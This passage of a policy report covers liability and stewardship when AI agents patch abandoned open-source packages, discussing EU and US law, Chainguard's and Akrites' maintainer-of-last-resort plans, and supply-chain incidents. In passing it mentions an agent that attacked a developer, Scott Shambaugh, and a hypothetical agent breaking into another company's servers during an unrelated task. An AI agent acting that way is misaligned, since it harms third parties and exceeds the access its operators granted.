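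People whose data leaks can instead claim compensation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, from an organisation that failed to protect their data properly. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must prove its security was adequate, although a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that it was inadequate. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear that the data will be misused can be enough for a claim.

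A separate directive would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents involving agents. For now, a claim that an operator was careless depends on each country's law.

### Whether the AI Act covers an agent that edits packages

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses such a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. If a company runs a commercial coding agent on an abandoned package, the agent's developer is normally the provider and the company is the deployer.

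The definition requires a deployer to be a person or an organisation, so Manita and Amari misplace the problem when they argue that these roles can't resolve a case in which the deployer is itself an autonomous agent. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had an operator, and the problem was that nobody knew who he was. The exception for personal use is a more serious gap, because a hobbyist who repairs packages with an agent probably isn't a deployer, however many programs use those packages.

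Even a professional operator has few duties under the Act, because most of a deployer's obligations concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Editing packages doesn't normally count as high-risk, so the Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk rules makes little difference here. The Act's transparency rules are more relevant, because they require providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act scheduled this duty for August 2026. It would have helped the developers who received emails from Kai Gritun, but it doesn't determine who pays for a bad patch.

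### Negligence, contract and product liability in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, so state law would govern most disputes. To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. For a faulty patch, the duty and the recognised type of loss are likely to be the hardest to prove.

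An operator owes no general duty to fix a stranger's package, but can become liable by choosing to fix it. Under a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, someone who undertakes a protective service for others, even for free, can be liable for physical harm if they do it carelessly and increase the risk. In many states, a separate doctrine called the economic loss rule prevents strangers from recovering purely financial losses in negligence. An operator would therefore face a much stronger claim over a patch that disables a hospital device than over one that leaks credit card numbers.

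Companies that hold personal data are easier to sue. After hackers stole the records of about 62,000 employees of the healthcare company UPMC, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2018 that the company had a duty to protect those records and that the economic loss rule didn't bar the employees' claim. Courts elsewhere have ruled differently.

Contracts matter more between businesses. A company that sells software can promise to fix flaws within a certain time, accept liability up to a fixed sum, or exclude liability almost entirely. AI developers' terms typically make customers responsible for checking the model's output and for how they use it. An operator who publishes a faulty patch may therefore recover little from the company whose model wrote it.

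Product liability could help an injured person bring a claim against the AI developer without a contract, but US courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes some movement away from that position in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, where a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The decision gives only limited support to a claim over a patch, because a chatbot's user receives its output directly, while an operator, a publisher and a software company may all have had a chance to stop the patch.

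Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation* notes that the defendant can still argue that they took ordinary care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that the AI didn't cause it. An operator who had the patch tested in fifty dependent packages would have a much better defence than one who published it without reading it.

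### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would make AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors describe it as a minimum that states could exceed.

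The liability rule clearly fits an agent that breaks into another company's servers while doing an unrelated task. It fits a faulty patch less clearly, because the agent did what the operator asked but did it badly, and a person then chose to publish the result. People whose data leaked would be third parties, but the rule's final wording would determine whether writing six careless lines of code counts as an action "against" them.

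Making the developer pay would give it a reason to improve the model's code, and it would usually have more money than the operator. But the developer can't see how carefully each operator tests a patch or how many programs will install it. If the developer had to pay for all losses, operators would have less reason to test patches. The Institute for Law & AI recommended joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any responsible party, and that party can usually seek contributions from the others. This protects victims better when an operator is poor or anonymous, and careless operators can still be held liable.

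Two U.S. proposals would also widen liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, has separate rules for developers and deployers. The text from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, which would include the hobbyist whom the EU's AI Act leaves out. According to the UIC Law Library, deployers would be liable if they substantially altered or misused the system. An operator who only asked for a patch probably hasn't done either.

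Another Senate draft would cover financial losses and make some contractual waivers unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Both changes would matter a great deal for data breaches, where most harm is financial and most contracts limit liability.

### A patch that leaks customers' records

Suppose the agent's six-line patch to the parser stops the endless loop and passes all the tests, but sometimes attaches a value to the wrong label. A company that makes software for online shops includes the patched library in an update. An attacker discovers that a crafted request makes the software treat him as an administrator, and downloads the names, addresses and order histories of one retailer's 40,000 customers. The breach costs the retailer €2 million.

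The customers would most likely claim against the retailer first, because it held their data. In the EU they could claim under the GDPR, and in the United States they could try a negligence claim. If all the retailer did was install an update promptly, it would have a reasonable defence, but in the EU it would have to prove that its security was adequate.

The retailer would then seek compensation from the software company. If their contract caps the company's liability at €100,000, the retailer bears at least €1.9 million itself, unless it can prove gross negligence or something else that defeats the cap. What the software company can recover depends on who published the patch.

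| Who supplied the patch | Cyber Resilience Act | EU strict product liability | Most likely claim after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer operator, for free | No duties | Excluded | Negligence, with little chance of payment |
| A paid patching service | A manufacturer's duties | Applies, but not to leaked data | Breach of contract by its customers |
| A non-profit foundation | Probably the duties of an open-source software steward | Usually excluded | Negligence |
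| The company that shipped the update | A manufacturer's duties | Applies, but not to leaked data | Breach of contract by the retailer |

A volunteer who ran the agent, read the patch and published it as a free fork would probably owe nothing. The licence disclaims liability to the software company, and the company's customers would struggle to show that she owed them a duty of care. The case against her would be stronger if she had taken over the original name and let the agent publish to thousands of dependents without anyone reading the change. A court might consider that grossly negligent, and the disclaimer might then not protect her, though she might still be unable to pay €2 million.

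If the software company bought the patch from a service, it has a contract to rely on. A service that promised to have an engineer review every patch would be in breach if no engineer had reviewed this one. If the service promised only reasonable efforts, the software company would have to show that the testing was poor. The service can also buy insurance and include the cost in its price, which a volunteer can't do.

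The foundation has roughly the same legal protections as the volunteer. But it is identifiable, has staff and may have money, so suing it is more practical than suing the volunteer. The foundation would be wise to record who reviewed the patch and what they tested, because a court would ask whether its process was reasonable.

The company that shipped the update is the most exposed of the four, at least to the retailer. It chose the library, decided to include the new version and could have tested it in its own product. It would also have to report the attack under the Cyber Resilience Act. A mistake in the patch wouldn't excuse the company, whether an agent or an unknown volunteer wrote it.

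The model's developer would be difficult to hold liable under current law, because the customers have no contract with the developer and several people accepted the patch after the model wrote it. The registry only hosted the file.

Businesses can pass part of a loss back through their contracts, but usually only as far as the first company that took the library for free. This gives companies a good reason to pay for a maintained version or test free ones carefully. It also means an operator who takes on a thousand packages and publishes careless fixes for free faces very little legal pressure, though the operator may know better than anyone how little the fixes were checked.

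### Whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the trouble with such machines goes deeper than missing statutes. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. The behaviour of a learning machine comes partly from its experience, so its makers and operators can't predict it in principle.
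3. They therefore lack the control that responsibility requires.
4. Society must either stop using such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

The parser patch seems to be an example. Nobody wrote the faulty lines by hand, and neither the model's developer nor the operator could have predicted them.

The usual reply is that people still make the decisions that matter. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to design machines and assign responsibility for them. Here, somebody gave the agent access to the code, somebody gave it or its operator publish rights, and the software company chose to ship the update. Each of them could have refused or asked for more tests.

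This reply defeats the third step for ordinary patches. An operator can't foresee which line will be wrong, but can foresee that some patches will contain errors and can measure how often. Employers don't know which mistakes a new programmer will make either, which is why they review the work. Liability for negligence generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. Strict liability doesn't require the manufacturer to have foreseen the particular defect, although EU countries may allow a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it.

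But the reply is weaker when everyone has been careful. Suppose the operator used a good agent, a second agent reviewed the patch, a person read it, and fifty dependents passed their tests. No one was negligent, yet 40,000 people's records have leaked. Those people may have no claim, because EU strict liability does not cover leaked data. The same gap in compensation would exist if a careful human volunteer had written the patch.

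Agents could still widen the responsibility gap. As they become more reliable than human reviewers, it will be more reasonable to publish their work without reading it, so courts will find fewer operators negligent. The remaining faults will be ones that careful people miss. Matthias will then be partly right, because there may be nobody to blame for a particular fault, although people will still be responsible for deciding to rely on agents.

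Compensation doesn't have to depend on blame. Legislators could extend strict liability to leaked data and place it on companies that sell software, which can insure themselves and choose their components. Extending it to unpaid operators would be a mistake, since many would stop publishing fixes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, giving companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. That might encourage more careful work on abandoned packages, but the retailer's customers would still bear the cost of any faults the audits missed.

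## Proposals for a maintainer of last resort and other stewards

Registries have nobody who could review a stranger's fix to an abandoned package and stay available if it goes wrong. A steward, a body that takes continuing responsibility for a package it may not have written, could do that work. In June 2026 two organisations proposed one kind of steward, a maintainer of last resort, which publishes fixes when a package's own maintainers are unreachable or unable to act. The software security company Chainguard planned a small service to fork and repair such packages. The Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a coalition of about twenty members, and made serving as a maintainer of last resort one of its tasks.

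### How Lorenc's service would work

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, set out the first plan in *The Maintainer of Last Resort*. He wrote that people who use AI to find flaws often have a working patch too, but nowhere useful to put it if the maintainer doesn't respond. A patch in a blog post protects almost nobody, because most organisations install finished packages from a registry. He worried that without a maintainer of last resort, cloud providers and security companies would each publish their own forks, and users would have to guess which of three patched copies of the same logging library to trust.

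For the two-hundred-line parser, his plan would go like this:

1. The company reports the endless loop to a central security team, which tries to contact the owner. If she publishes a fix in time, the service does nothing.
2. If the team can't find her, or she can't fix the flaw in time, the service makes a single, officially recognised fork.
3. An engineer reviews and merges the six-line patch that came with the report. If a report comes without a patch, the engineer writes one.
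4. The service publishes the fork on npm with a signature, a provenance attestation and a list of its components.
5. Anyone who finds another flaw in the parser reports it to the service.
6. The service announces when its support for the fork will end. If the owner returns before then, she can take over again.

The trigger applies not only to abandoned packages but also to those whose maintainers answer every email but work too slowly. PyPI lets such owners keep their package's name. Lorenc doesn't know whether the service should wait a week or a month. He suggests shorter waits for severe flaws and longer ones for projects that have responded in the past, with rules set in advance so that staff don't have to judge each case.

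The service also can't stop others from forking the same package. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counts five industry efforts announced within two months, including Akrites and Chainguard's coalition, Athena. The US government has also started a clearinghouse for flaws. SecurityWeek noted that many of Akrites' members also belonged to Athena. This overlap may help the groups agree on one fork per package, but they aren't required to.

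The plan is weakest on getting the fork to users. Lorenc argues that a fix exists only in theory until it is where users' tools already look, but those tools look for the parser under its old name, and the fork would have a new one. In the npm study by Miller and colleagues, only 18% of active projects removed a dependency after it was abandoned. A larger share would probably switch to a recognised fork with a security fix, because it gives them both a reason to switch and a replacement. Indirect dependents would still be hard to reach, as with any fork.

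Chainguard sells secured builds of open-source software, so it has a commercial interest in the plan. It would run the service on its own build system with its own staff, who would learn about serious flaws before most of their competitors. Lorenc writes that no for-profit company should own such a service permanently. If the service works, he wants to move it to a neutral organisation and help fund it from outside. If it fails, Chainguard will publish what it learned. He doesn't say when the move would happen or how to judge whether the service has worked, so Chainguard would decide both.

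### What five engineers could fix

Lorenc assumes that automation would build and publish the releases, leaving an engineer about two hours of work per fix. Five engineers would have a few thousand hours a year, enough for 1,000 to 2,000 fixes. He estimates the cost at $2 million to $4 million a year. That works out to between $1,000 per fix ($2 million for 2,000 fixes) and $4,000 per fix ($4 million for 1,000).

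Those figures assume that most reports arrive with a usable patch. Lorenc expects the engineers would complete a few hundred fixes a year if they had to write most of the patches. At 300, each would cost roughly $6,700 to $13,300. He calls the estimate "a wild-assed guess at either end" and wants to run the service partly to find out the real number.

Five full-time engineers could plausibly make 2,000 fixes a year, which would take 4,000 of their roughly 9,000 working hours. The remaining hours would have to cover searching for maintainers, answering users and handling later reports, and that work would grow every year. If the service fixed 1,500 different packages a year and supported each fork for three years, it would be responsible for 4,500 packages by the end of the third year, or 900 per engineer. In the maintained projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, 3.7% of agents'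 changes needed repair within a month. At that rate, the service would also have about 55 faulty fixes to correct each year.

In two hours, a reviewer can read a short patch and run some dependents' tests, but cannot learn the design of an unfamiliar library, and so could easily approve a parser that rejects empty labels. Lorenc accepts that some patches need deep expertise and some flaws have no clean fix. The service would handle those slowly or not at all.

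A team this small could still make a real difference. Nesbitt's tests suggest that about 1,500 critical abandoned projects have serious flaws. If each needed one fix, five engineers could finish in about a year at Lorenc's higher rate, or in five years at 300 fixes a year. New flaws would keep appearing, and Glasswing's backlog of unpatched reports shows how fast they can arrive. To keep the work manageable, Lorenc would fix only the latest version of each package. He admits that this is almost certainly not enough, because critical infrastructure often runs on older versions that are hard to upgrade.

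Size also affects who could pay. Lorenc thinks a five-person service could be a small non-profit funded by the companies that rely on it, like the one that runs Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. A team of fifty would cost more than $20 million a year, and he thinks that would require funding from a government or an industry consortium.

### Akrites

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, launched Akrites on 25 June (Linux Foundation, 2026). The founding members include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, the Rust Foundation, and Chainguard. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, is providing the initial funding. Each member also pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault,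 2026). The 19 signatories of the launch announcement would therefore supply 19 to 190 engineers, far more than Lorenc's five. However, they would mostly work on projects that still have maintainers.

Akrites plans to collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates, check that the rest are real, help fix them and coordinate their publication. Alan Coopersmith (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, compared this with the private mailing list that Linux distributions already share, where Andres Freund reported the xz backdoor. Projects use that list only for the last stage, to give distributions early access to a finished fix. Coopersmith, who works on Oracle's Solaris operating system, hoped Akrites would use the existing list instead of creating another.

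Akrites's software builds on VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University system for coordinating vulnerability reports. Akrites has added language models that identify duplicate reports and write patches. Christopher Robinson, its chief technology officer, told Poireault in August that he had already received thousands of reports and that about 30% were duplicates. Engineers from the member companies were about to test the platform's security, and Akrites intends to release the software for anyone to use.

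For packages with maintainers, Akrites promises to return fixes to the original project on the maintainers' terms. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as maintainer of last resort for the latest version. The launch announcement doesn't define "critical" or "active", or specify what a fix would be named, how long Akrites would support it, or how a returning maintainer would get the package back. Lorenc's plan is more specific on all of these except the definition of "critical".

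Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. Since then, Akrites doesn't appear to have announced that the platform has started doing so, or named any package it has taken on as maintainer of last resort. It may have begun work quietly, since most of what it handles is confidential. But a fix for an abandoned package is only useful if it's public, so such a release would be hard to miss.

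Akrites also hasn't made clear who approves patches to an abandoned package, which has no maintainer to do it. It could be an engineer on loan from a member company, an Akrites employee or a committee. The choice matters because language models will write some of the patches and because the engineers' employers sell products that contain the packages. An engineer whose employer urgently needs a fix shouldn't be the only person to approve it. Akrites could require approval from someone at a different member company and publish that person's name with the release.

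### Secrecy when agents can find the same flaw

Akrites' members call confidentiality "non-negotiable" in their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*. They argue that an unpublished flaw in a widely used package is in effect a weapon, and that each additional party that knows about it makes a leak more likely.

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubts that such flaws are secret. He argues that if a language model found one, other people's models can find it too, so an embargo may only delay the fix. A security release in August supports his argument. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a flaw in cohttp, a web library for OCaml. Minutes after he opened the pull request, his own web server logged an attempt at that kind of attack. He then found that his agents could work out how to exploit the flaw from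 a rough idea of it.

His experience shows that secrets don't last and that leaks have become more dangerous, since a vague hint is now enough. The sensible response is to keep flaws secret for a much shorter time. The desktop software project GNOME has cut its deadline from 90 days to 30, because most of its maintainers who fix a flaw before the deadline do so in the first month. An abandoned package needs even less time, because embargoes exist mainly to let the maintainer prepare a fix. Once a steward has confirmed that there is no maintainer to wait for, it needs secrecy only long enough to test the patch and build the release.

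When more companies know about an unreleased security fix, more of them have to keep to the agreed release time. In October the PHP project, which develops a programming language for websites, prepared fixes for two flaws that could let attackers run code on a server. Nesbitt's *This Week in Package Management* for 24 October 2026 reports that Chainguard published software containing the fixes more than six hours before the coordinated release. The flaws' reference numbers had leaked by then, and the project had moved the release forward by a day, so secrecy had already weakened. Still, Chainguard is a founding member of Akrites and wants to run a service that would receive reports of flaws like these, so it should explain publicly what went wrong.

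### The oss-security debate

Many open-source developers first discussed Akrites on oss-security, a public mailing list about software flaws, where the argument began in a thread about GNOME's new rules. *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perez, 2026) quotes a message in which Eli Schwartz wrote that he had heard that Akrites would declare itself maintainer of any project that didn't fix flaws "fast enough", and that members could pay their dues in AI computing credits. He thought the companies should instead give maintainers the money they had lacked for twenty years. Perez asked where Akrites had said any of this. The launch announcement calls for engineers or funding and doesn't mention credits, although Microsoft promised to contribute AI technology.

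David Wheeler, who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the promise covers only packages with no active maintainer. That corrects Schwartz on the announced policy, but Sebastian Pipping pointed out that "no active maintainer" is not the same as "no maintainer". He asked for an official answer on how many weeks without a fix, or without any activity, would make someone inactive. Greg Kroah-Hartman suggested that Akrites might use the method in an article about abandoned dependencies on Alpha-Omega's website, but Pipping still had no official answer.

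The definition of abandonment would greatly change which projects Akrites could take over. Nesbitt's survey found about four times as many inactive repositories as dead ones by his test. That test also requires a year of silence for projects that nobody has archived, which is too long to wait when attackers are already using a flaw. A workable rule might combine a record of long silence with a short, well-publicised attempt to reach the owner about the specific flaw.

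Emily Shepherd objected that a licence may allow forks but forbid anyone else to use the project's name, and that it still applies after the maintainer stops work. She couldn't see how an organisation could appoint itself maintainer regardless of the licence. Aaron Rainbolt thought this was pedantic, because Akrites could choose a new name. The Linux Foundation had already done that with Valkey, a fork of the Redis database that it set up after Redis changed its licence.

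Rainbolt's test case was cJSON, a C library for reading and writing JSON, a common data format. He said that it was unmaintained and that AI had found many flaws in it, so everyone who used it was exposed and would remain so. He didn't think its licence required a fork to change its name, but argued that even if it did, a renamed library with the flaws fixed would be much better than no fixed version.

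Rainbolt is right about the licence problem, but renaming makes it harder to reach users. Valkey had large companies behind it and users who knew they were running Redis, whereas many people who run cJSON don't know it. Developers often copy cJSON's source files into their own programs because the library is so small, and those copies don't appear in any manifest or lockfile. Linux distributions could switch everyone who uses their cJSON package to a repaired fork, but anyone with a private copy would have to find it first. An agent that searches source code for copies of cJSON might help users as much as one that writes the patches. Akrites hasn't said it will take on cJSON, and Rainbolt didn't claim it would.

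Demi Marie Obenour argued that companies want such a body because they want a contract that guarantees a fix within a certain time. A volunteer may refuse to sign one even for good money, she wrote, and only a team can promise that someone will always be available while still giving everyone time off. Jacob Bachmeyer, quoting her message, agreed that this was a legitimate service and close to what distributions already do. But he found it hostile that Akrites had appointed itself. He recalled that complaints about an unmaintained project had helped "Jia Tan" gain control of xz.

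The comparison with xz is only partly fair. The people who put pressure on Lasse Collin wanted him to share his project with an attacker, while a fork takes nothing from the original maintainer except perhaps some users. But there is a conflict of interest, because the same companies could send a volunteer a hundred reports, judge that he was fixing them too slowly and publish the fork that replaced him. Somebody who doesn't work for those companies should decide whether a maintainer is active.

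### One channel that everybody trusts

Lorenc argues that if his service falls behind, nobody is worse off than today, because the code remains open and others can fork it again. He says a breach would leave people worse off than if Chainguard had never built the service, because the attacker would get a "skeleton key" to every system that trusts it. He is right that a breach would be far worse, but his first claim is a little too generous. Users who switch to a fork may stop looking for a permanent replacement, and if the service then neglects the fork, they have lost that time.

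An October attack on LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to AI models, shows how such a breach could happen. Nesbitt reports that an attacker published a version that collected passwords and access keys whenever Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. The attacker apparently had stolen access tokens for three engineers' accounts, and used the first to change the release process and start a release, the second to approve it, and the third to delete the records. A second person's approval is a good defence against one careless or dishonest engineer, but it didn't stop an attacker who controlled both accounts.

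The release's source record also listed the repository as Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. Few people would notice the extra hyphen, but a tool could easily reject any release whose source repository had changed. A steward could set this up for all its packages and ask another organisation to rebuild each release from the public source before anyone installs it. It should also avoid letting any single account, key or machine publish every fork.

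Good records make recovery easier. On 23 November an attacker ran commands on the Hex registry's servers for 13 minutes. According to Nesbitt's *This Week in Package Management* for 28 November 2026, Hex matched all 23 releases from that period to its audit log and compared its package files with their checksums, which would reveal any alteration. It found no tampering, but it didn't log database reads, so it couldn't rule out that the attacker had copied email addresses and password hashes. A steward should keep such logs where its publishing accounts can't change them, so that an attacker can't delete them as the LiteLLM attacker did.

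### Giving a package back

Lorenc wants the procedure for returning a package to its maintainer to be written before anyone needs it. It would cover how a maintainer announces a return, how long the service reviews the situation, and how the service retires its fork or merges it into the original without stranding users. He adds that no one wants to "hand the keys back to Jia Tan," the pseudonymous maintainer who put a backdoor in XZ Utils.

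The owner of the parser would still hold the package's name on npm, so the service would mainly return her users and the job of receiving security reports. She could merge the patch and publish it as 1.4.3, and the fork's last release could direct people to the original. Users who had switched to the fork would have to switch back, and some wouldn't bother, so the service should keep the fork safe for a while after she returns.

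It would also need to confirm that the person returning was really her. An email from her old address wouldn't be enough, because addresses can change hands, as nearly happened when Michael Foord's domain went up for auction. A signature from an old key would be better evidence, as would the word of people who had worked with her. Somebody outside the project should then review her first few releases, which would also protect her if an attacker had taken over her accounts.

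If the original maintainer never returns, the service could find a successor or stop supporting the fork on the announced date. A firm date lets careful users plan, but few users respond when npm packages are abandoned, which suggests that many others would do nothing. The fork would then become an abandoned package itself. Before ending support, the service should count how many projects still use the fork and extend the date if attackers are likely to target it.

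Lorenc's most promising idea may be to let maintainers hand over a package before they disappear. He points out that Collin was exhausted and had no safe way to leave xz. If an owner gives a steward publish rights, the steward can release fixes under the original name, so users don't have to switch to another package. This avoids licence disputes, and nobody has to decide whether the owner is still active. The steward would hold publish rights for many popular packages, which makes its security even more important.

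### Volunteer organisations, foundations and paid maintainers

Chainguard already runs a programme, EmeritOSS, that takes over mature, stable projects when their maintainers step away. Lorenc bases his view that a small team could look after many packages on this programme. Chainguard approves the changes, pays for the work and deals with complaints. This arrangement is quick, but it depends on one company's continued interest, so Lorenc wants his larger service to become independent.

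Volunteer-run organisations have maintained packages collectively for much longer. Zimmermann (2020), in *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, examined about 50,000 packages, each used by at least two active projects with different owners. A third belonged to an organisation with two or more public members. Of the rest, only a third had more than one person with probable write access, so about 45% of all the packages depended on a single person.

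Zimmermann argues that a community organisation makes it easier to replace a maintainer. Without one, several users may each repair the same abandoned package without knowing about each other, and anyone who publishes a fork has to promise to look after it alone. An organisation lets them share the work, and other members can take over when someone leaves. Members approve changes and can reverse them, and users can complain to the organisation if a maintainer won't listen. It costs little money, but it needs people who care about the software.

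A recent case shows that such a group can handle serious flaws. Vox Pupuli maintains OpenVox, a fork of Puppet, which companies use to configure large numbers of servers. The open-source edition of Puppet no longer gets updates, even security fixes. Nesbitt's *This Week in Package Management* for 7 November 2026 reports that Vox Pupuli fixed three critical flaws that affected every known version of Puppet. One let a machine with a certificate for evil.target.example.com pass as target.example.com. But Puppet has many professional users with a reason to help, and a forty-line utility is unlikely to attract a group like that.

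A foundation can instead hold a project's name and accounts while the project's maintainers continue to approve changes. If a maintainer disappears, the foundation can give somebody else access so that merged fixes can still be released. Donors and member companies usually pay for this. Holding the accounts doesn't supply anyone to write or review fixes, and as Zimmermann notes, belonging to an organisation doesn't guarantee that a package will stay maintained. A foundation that provides sustained support may also have the duties of an "open-source software steward" under EU law.

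If a package's existing maintainers are still there, paying them is the best way to keep people who know the software. PHP shows the benefits and limits of this funding. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that a German government agency, the Sovereign Tech Agency, funded an audit in 2024, and that follow-up work found early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws fixed in October 2026. According to Nesbitt, the fix stalled for months while the security team considered competing approaches. Engineers paid by the PHP Foundation then did much of the work that made the release possible. An audit alone would have left the project with a known problem and nobody free to solve it. In the OpenSSF article, Borek and Linksvayer add that a published fix protects only those who install it, so governments should also help the organisations that run the software to update.

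### Project rules that agents can read

A steward with thousands of forks would also need a consistent way to check what agents send it. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called an Agent Governance Manifest, which a project keeps in its repository. The file lists the risky parts of the code, the evidence required for a change to each part, what the human contributor must confirm, and the conditions for review. An agent reads the file and prepares a package of evidence with its pull request. The maintainer gets a list of anything missing. The manifest does not give agents the power to merge changes.

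The parser's manifest might class any change to how the parser splits text as high risk. An agent proposing such a change would have to include a test for the endless loop and results from fifty dependents, and a named person would have to confirm that they had read the patch. The reviewer could see at once whether any of this was missing.

Gao and colleagues examined 50 repositories on GitHub and found that none had a complete set of rules of this kind, although many had general contribution guides and instructions for agents. They then asked 15 people to review sample contributions with and without the manifest's materials. Reviewers identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the materials and 15 of 37 without them. They also rated the manifest's materials as more helpful, at 6.14 out of 7 compared with 3.27. In a separate test, another 15 people used the manifest to prepare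 45 contributions. All 45 recorded the main facts correctly, and 41 passed a strict format check.

The experiment is good evidence that people can use the manifest, but weak evidence that it would keep faulty code out. Reviewers would be expected to name the risk levels better with a file that explains them. The experiment didn't measure whether they caught more bugs. A neat package of evidence could also make reviewers too trusting if the agent had misunderstood the flaw. Reviewers should run the tests themselves instead of relying on the agent's report.

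An abandoned package has no maintainer to write a manifest or apply one. A steward could write one for all its forks, so that outsiders could see the standard it claims to follow. Maintainers could also add a manifest while they are still active, stating who may publish a security fix if they disappear and whether that person may use AI. Operators would then know much of what they now have to guess when a maintainer doesn't respond.

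### Approval, reversal and complaints

The arrangements differ most in who can stop a bad change and where a user can take a complaint.

| Arrangement | Who approves a change | Who can reverse it | Who hears complaints | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenc's service | Its engineers | Its engineers | The service itself | Chainguard at first, then companies that rely on it |
| Akrites, for abandoned packages | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Member companies and Alpha-Omega |
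| EmeritOSS | Chainguard | Chainguard | Chainguard | Chainguard |
| Community organisation | Volunteer maintainers | Any member with the necessary access | The other members | Volunteers, mostly with their time |
| Foundation custody | The project's maintainers | The maintainers, or people the foundation appoints | The maintainers, then the foundation | Donors and member companies |
| Paid maintainers | The project's maintainers | The project's maintainers | The project, and sometimes its funder | Governments, companies and donors |
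| Governance manifest | The project's maintainers or steward | The same people | The same people | Contributors, by preparing evidence, and reviewers, by checking it |

Reversing a change usually means publishing another version, since users may already have installed the faulty one. They can return to the earlier release, but that brings back the flaw the patch fixed. The steward therefore needs someone who can correct a bad fix within hours, including at weekends. Akrites could probably provide that cover more easily than a group of volunteers.

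Lorenc promises to publish his service's policies, patches, review records and reasons for difficult decisions. That is more openness than most companies offer, and it would let outsiders find mistakes. In Bovens's terms, these records are still only the material for an account, because nobody outside the service could demand an explanation or order it to withdraw a fork. If the parser's owner returned to find that a fork had broken her library for half its users, she could complain only to the people who had published the fork.

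A small independent panel could hear such complaints, much as a working group at the Python Software Foundation settles disputes over names on PyPI. Its members could come from registries, distributions and volunteer projects, but not from companies that fund the steward or supply its engineers. The panel would need the power to make the steward correct or withdraw a release, and registries could enforce its decisions by suspending the steward's publishing accounts. It could also decide when a maintainer counts as inactive.
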